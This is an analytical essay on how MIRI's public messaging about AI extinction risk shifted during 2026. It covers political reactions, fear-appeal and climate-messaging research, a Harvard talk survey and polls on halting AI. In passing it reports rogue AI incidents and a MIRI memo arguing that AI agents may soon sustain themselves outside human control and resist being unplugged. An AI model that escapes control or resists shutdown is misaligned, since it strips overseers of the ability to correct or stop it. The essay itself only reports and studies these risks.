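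Politicians became much more interested that month. On 9 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone. The post had more than 170 million views within days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed. President Trump disagreed, calling the claim that AI would take over the world a hoax and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

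Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon hadn't said what people were supposed to do. Yudkowsky had faced a similar problem in his Bankless interview. By 2026 MIRI had a draft treaty and a list of first steps to offer anyone who asked.

Soares told the magazine Intelligencer that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. But when he arranged to meet one representative in Washington that month, about six ended up stopping by to ask how much time was left and what they should do. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi quotes this account and adds that Representative Greg Casar became convinced of the danger by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Casar and Sanders then announced legislation to ban superintelligence and work towards an international ban. Casar's case is the most direct connection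 between MIRI's book and a proposed law.

Britain already had a similar bill. The MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. That was the day before Coxon resigned, so Coxon's warning can't have prompted it. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that drafts such bills, argued that merely slowing AI down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. MIRI had the same difficulty with the good news of 2026, because most of the people who had changed their position wanted to slow the race, or to be able to slow it, while MIRI wanted to stop it.

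MIRI's tone changed after September. In a statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf, Scher wrote that "only recently has this danger become known in the policy world". By early November MIRI had also published an update, which opens with "Meeting the moment". In it, MIRI declared that "the global conversation on AI has begun" and cited Coxon's resignation, the calls from chief executives and over a thousand employees for a potential slowdown, and a series of rogue AI incidents. In December 2025 MIRI was still waiting to see whether policymakers' interest would lead to anything.

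MIRI made a new claim about politics within weeks of events that justified it, which is largely what the belief explanation predicts. In 2022 Yudkowsky had expected nobody to listen, but he could hardly have said that after September 2026. Still, MIRI claimed only that people were having a conversation, not that they had reached an agreement.

The events also test Soares's 2022 doubts about the effect of an alarming accident. Coxon thought people had responded to him because they had seen the cyberattacks of the previous months. If he was right, the attacks helped change the debate in a way Soares's essay gave little reason to expect. Soares could fairly reply that he had been writing about policy, and that announcing a bill is much easier than passing one.

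Voters were also paying more attention to AI. The pollster David Shor, whom thezvi quotes, found that the importance voters gave to AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Shor also found that 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Such polling gives a congressman a reason to attend Soares's meeting, but perhaps not yet to risk an election over a treaty.

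Trump's reaction was especially bad news for MIRI because in May, Bourgon had placed some of his hope in winning Trump over. Four months later, Trump had heard the warning from the heads of the companies themselves and publicly dismissed it.

MIRI remained more encouraging about China. Rogero maintains a memo of statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures, and updated it on 13 October. He argues that China has consistently signalled since at least 2017 that it is willing to engage on global AI governance. If so, some of the evidence was available in 2021, when Yudkowsky dismissed the idea that a few major governments could solve the problem together. MIRI's greater hope for cooperation with China therefore can't come entirely from new events; its staff also started looking for signs they had previously ignored, as people tend to do once their plan depends on such signs.

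Soares was still giving grim odds in the autumn. In October, Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* compared his ten-year estimate of more than 50% with figures of around 10% from Geoffrey Hinton and more than 10% from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Soares wanted governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems but let researchers pursue narrow ones, such as those for cancer research or safer self-driving cars. Lawmakers' new interest may have raised his estimate of the chance of a halt, but his overall forecast was still far more pessimistic than Hinton's or Hubinger's.

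By the end of November, the limits of the industry's support were clearer. In a second essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that people could build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States isn't that many years ahead of China, so he thought such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. He wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the Americans were serious.

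In its newest memo as of early December, MIRI argued that AI agents will probably soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control. It was responding to the suggestion that a company or government could simply unplug a rogue agent. If MIRI is right, governments moving as slowly as they did in 2026 would not agree on a halt in time.

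## How people respond to warnings with and without hope

The audience explanation assumes that general readers must believe a danger can be avoided before they will act on a warning. If so, MIRI had a tactical reason to sound hopeful in public, whatever its leaders believed. If voters were already receptive to a halt, a halt was more likely, and MIRI also had a factual reason for hope. Experiments on persuasion provide evidence about the tactical reason, and opinion polls about the factual one. Both can show what would have been effective, but not why Yudkowsky and Soares wrote as they did.

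### Fear and efficacy

In psychology, a fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice by describing the harm they will suffer otherwise. According to *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of stories meant to discourage heavy drinking, one of the most widely used theories is that frightened people either control the danger by doing what the message recommends or control their fear by resisting the message.

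Which of these they do should depend on whether they believe they can take an action (self-efficacy) and whether they believe it would work (response efficacy). When Soares asks people to call their representatives, they can easily do it, but they may doubt that a phone call will lead to a treaty.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. The outcome was a combination of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and the researchers measured the effect as:

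d = (average of the frightened group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The last column of the table assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Messages | Samples | d | Where the average recipient would rank in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 248 | 0.29 | 61st percentile |
| With an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 | 67th percentile |
| Without one | 154 | 0.21 | 58th percentile |

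Warnings that offered a way out had about twice the effect of those that didn't, but both kinds worked. The researchers also tested the claim that warnings without a way out backfire, and their results contradicted it. This evidence suggests that writers can persuade the public more effectively by offering a way out, but that a bleak message can still have some effect.

Moderately and very frightening messages did not clearly differ in effectiveness, though only 21 samples allowed the comparison. Fear appeals worked better when they recommended something people do once (d = 0.43) than something they must keep doing (d = 0.21). MIRI asks for both a pledge to march, which takes a minute to sign, and a political campaign, which may take years.

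The benefit of efficacy statements is less certain than the table suggests, because the evidence for it comes largely from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Some experiments that directly tested adding an efficacy statement found a large benefit. In one by Wong and Cappella, the warning had no effect without the statement (d = −0.01) and a large effect with it (d = 0.81). But in an experiment on exercise by Wurtele and Maddux, the warning with no efficacy statement had the largest effect (d = 1.42), although each comparison involved only 40 people.

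Most of the research is also about health. Unlike quitting smoking, achieving a treaty requires other people's cooperation. Only 13 of the samples concerned the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24.

Researchers still disagree about fear appeals. The University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts these findings with a 2013 analysis of six studies, in which frightening people had only a limited effect even when they felt able to act. Changing behaviour may be harder than changing attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles. Only one of them measured what people did, and that study found that a fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine. MIRI needs people to act, so even a large change in attitudes might not be enough.

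### Hopeful and pessimistic climate messages

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI risk than smoking is, because addressing it also depends on governments. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about the world's progress in cutting carbon emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to act on climate change than those who read the pessimistic one. The optimistic message did not increase their sense of efficacy.

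This hopeful message described progress other people had already made, so readers could reasonably conclude that their help was less needed. An efficacy statement describes what readers can do and why it might work. MIRI has used both kinds of hope. The book's advice to call politicians is about efficacy, while MIRI's late 2026 announcement that "the global conversation on AI has begun" is about progress and might make some supporters complacent.

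Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a survey that separated two kinds of hope and two kinds of doubt:

| | Constructive | False or fatalistic |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | Nature will take care of it |
| Doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | Humans can't affect the climate |

People with either constructive attitude were more willing to contact officials, sign petitions or support climate policies. The false and fatalistic attitudes seemed to reduce engagement. This again reflects the distinction between pessimism and fatalism, and it supports Bourgon's worry about people who are alarmed but resigned. But the survey can't show whether the attitudes or the engagement came first, because people who are already active may look for reasons to hope.

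It may be hard to give people hope that politicians will respond to them. *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs* reports an experiment in which encouraging stories made readers feel more able to take part in politics. Stories that cast doubt on whether the political system responds to people lowered readers' confidence that it would, but encouraging stories did not measurably raise that confidence. If the same is true of messages about AI, Yudkowsky's remarks in 2021 and 2022 that nobody would listen could have done more harm than his later encouragement could undo.

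Other climate experiments had mixed results. Researchers writing in Scientific American reported that gloomy messages made people more likely to spread the word but less willing to put effort into a task that paid for planting trees. *Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior* reports that optimistic messages led people to do more for the environment. In *Narratives of hope and concern?*, roughly 880 people read about a Professor Wilson who was optimistic, pessimistic or neutral about the climate. His tone made no significant difference to his credibility, to how dangerous readers thought climate change was, or to their willingness to act.

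These results give MIRI a better reason to tell people what they can do than to tell them things are going well. They also suggest that scientists can sound gloomy without losing much credibility.

### Which warnings about AI work best

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argued that the message "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may put most people off, because they avoid reminders of death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, whose ranking of public worries had put extinction last.

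An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages chosen at random and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, followed by those about weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

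The method only compares messages with one another, so some theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people to act. The researchers also didn't test the same extinction warning with and without a way out, so their results can't show whether hope would have helped. Their explanation is also open to question because it draws on terror management theory, which concerns how people defend themselves against thoughts of death. Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested several of that theory's predictions and found support for none.

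Trippenbach and colleagues' other concern, that people have nothing to compare an AI disaster with, may matter less since the attacks of July 2026. That July and August, the consultancy Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women and recorded their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with every group. The sequence began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the attack on Hugging Face, and only then came to future catastrophes. These focus groups can't show how the whole country would respond, and the messages supported safety guardrails, not a halt.

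AI StopWatch takes much the same approach by covering jobs and privacy. The book instead puts extinction in its title, the subject that performed worst in the 2025 test. A message chosen purely for popularity would probably have led with a different subject, so the book was at least not tailored entirely to its audience.

### The survey at Soares's Harvard talk

Soares spoke about the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He talked for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, for 35 minutes, and then took audience questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken just before and just after the event.

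Kestin and Soares asked people how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if AI companies were to "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". People chose one of seven ranges. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match both surveys for 89 of them.

| Earlier knowledge of the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
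|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| All 89 | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the shift. Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range, so the median could only move from one midpoint to the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The experts' result depends on two people. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

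The newcomers' response suggests Soares can persuade people who haven't heard the argument before. But nobody surveyed a similar group that hadn't heard him, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even anonymously. This audience had also chosen to attend a talk about extinction. Their median estimate before it began was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

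*AI Persuasion Experiment Results (2016)* describes an older experiment that did include a control group. Reading a long essay on AI risk changed people's opinions by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. The Harvard survey had no follow-up.

The Harvard survey didn't measure hope. In their question, Kestin and Soares told people to assume that nobody would intervene, which ruled out a halt, the source of most of Soares's own hope. Someone could have come away more worried about an unrestrained race but also more confident that governments would stop it. Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether people thought a halt was possible or would do anything to support one.

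A direct test would give one group MIRI's warning by itself and another the same warning with its plan for a halt, then count how many people in each contacted a politician. It would need far more people than the Harvard survey. Suppose the plan adds 0.22 to d, the difference between fear appeals with and without efficacy statements. For an 80% chance of detecting this on a scale of attitudes or intentions at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need:

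2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.22² ≈ 324 people

### What voters think of a halt

In an October 2026 poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats thought it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Voters' support for a halt depends heavily on which alternatives pollsters offer them.

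The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 adults. The institute published it while promoting a statement that called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only after "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30% of Americans thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

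Three polls from 2026 offered more specific choices. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported on a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill from Sanders and Casar. Sada El-Balad reported on a Quinnipiac University poll in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The table paraphrases the choices.

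| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on systems more powerful than today's, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
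| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A company must prove it can control a smarter-than-human AI before building one | 82% agree |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Quinnipiac, autumn 2026 | Pause powerful AI to assess its safety, slow it down, keep the present pace, or speed up | 30% pause, 47% slow, 14% keep, 5% speed up |

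Most voters choose a pause or a ban when the only alternative is to do nothing, but most prefer safety standards when that option is available. Quinnipiac's respondents also preferred slowing AI to pausing it, by 47% to 30%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. MIRI's opponents will presumably offer voters one of these milder options, so the 68% is a poor guide to how a halt would fare in a political contest.

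The 82% may be more encouraging for MIRI. If its leaders are right that nobody can yet show how to control a smarter-than-human AI, that condition would amount to a ban on building one. But many of these voters may expect companies to meet the condition soon, and might stop supporting it if they learned that this could take decades.

Campaigners sometimes claim more support than their polls show. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. In the institute's survey, 5% supported the current lack of regulation, but the other 95% included people who wanted AI development to continue under stricter rules.

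Most people in that survey wanted a pause, but most also expected somebody to build superhuman AI. These are the resigned people Bourgon described, and they already agree with much of what MIRI wants. They may need more convincing that governments could prevent the danger than that it exists, so a believable plan might do more to persuade them than another warning.

The polls give MIRI some factual reason for hope, but they don't show that a halt is near. In a July 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This gave MIRI evidence that the public was receptive before it published its new strategy in January 2024. More than three years after the poll, no government had agreed to a halt.
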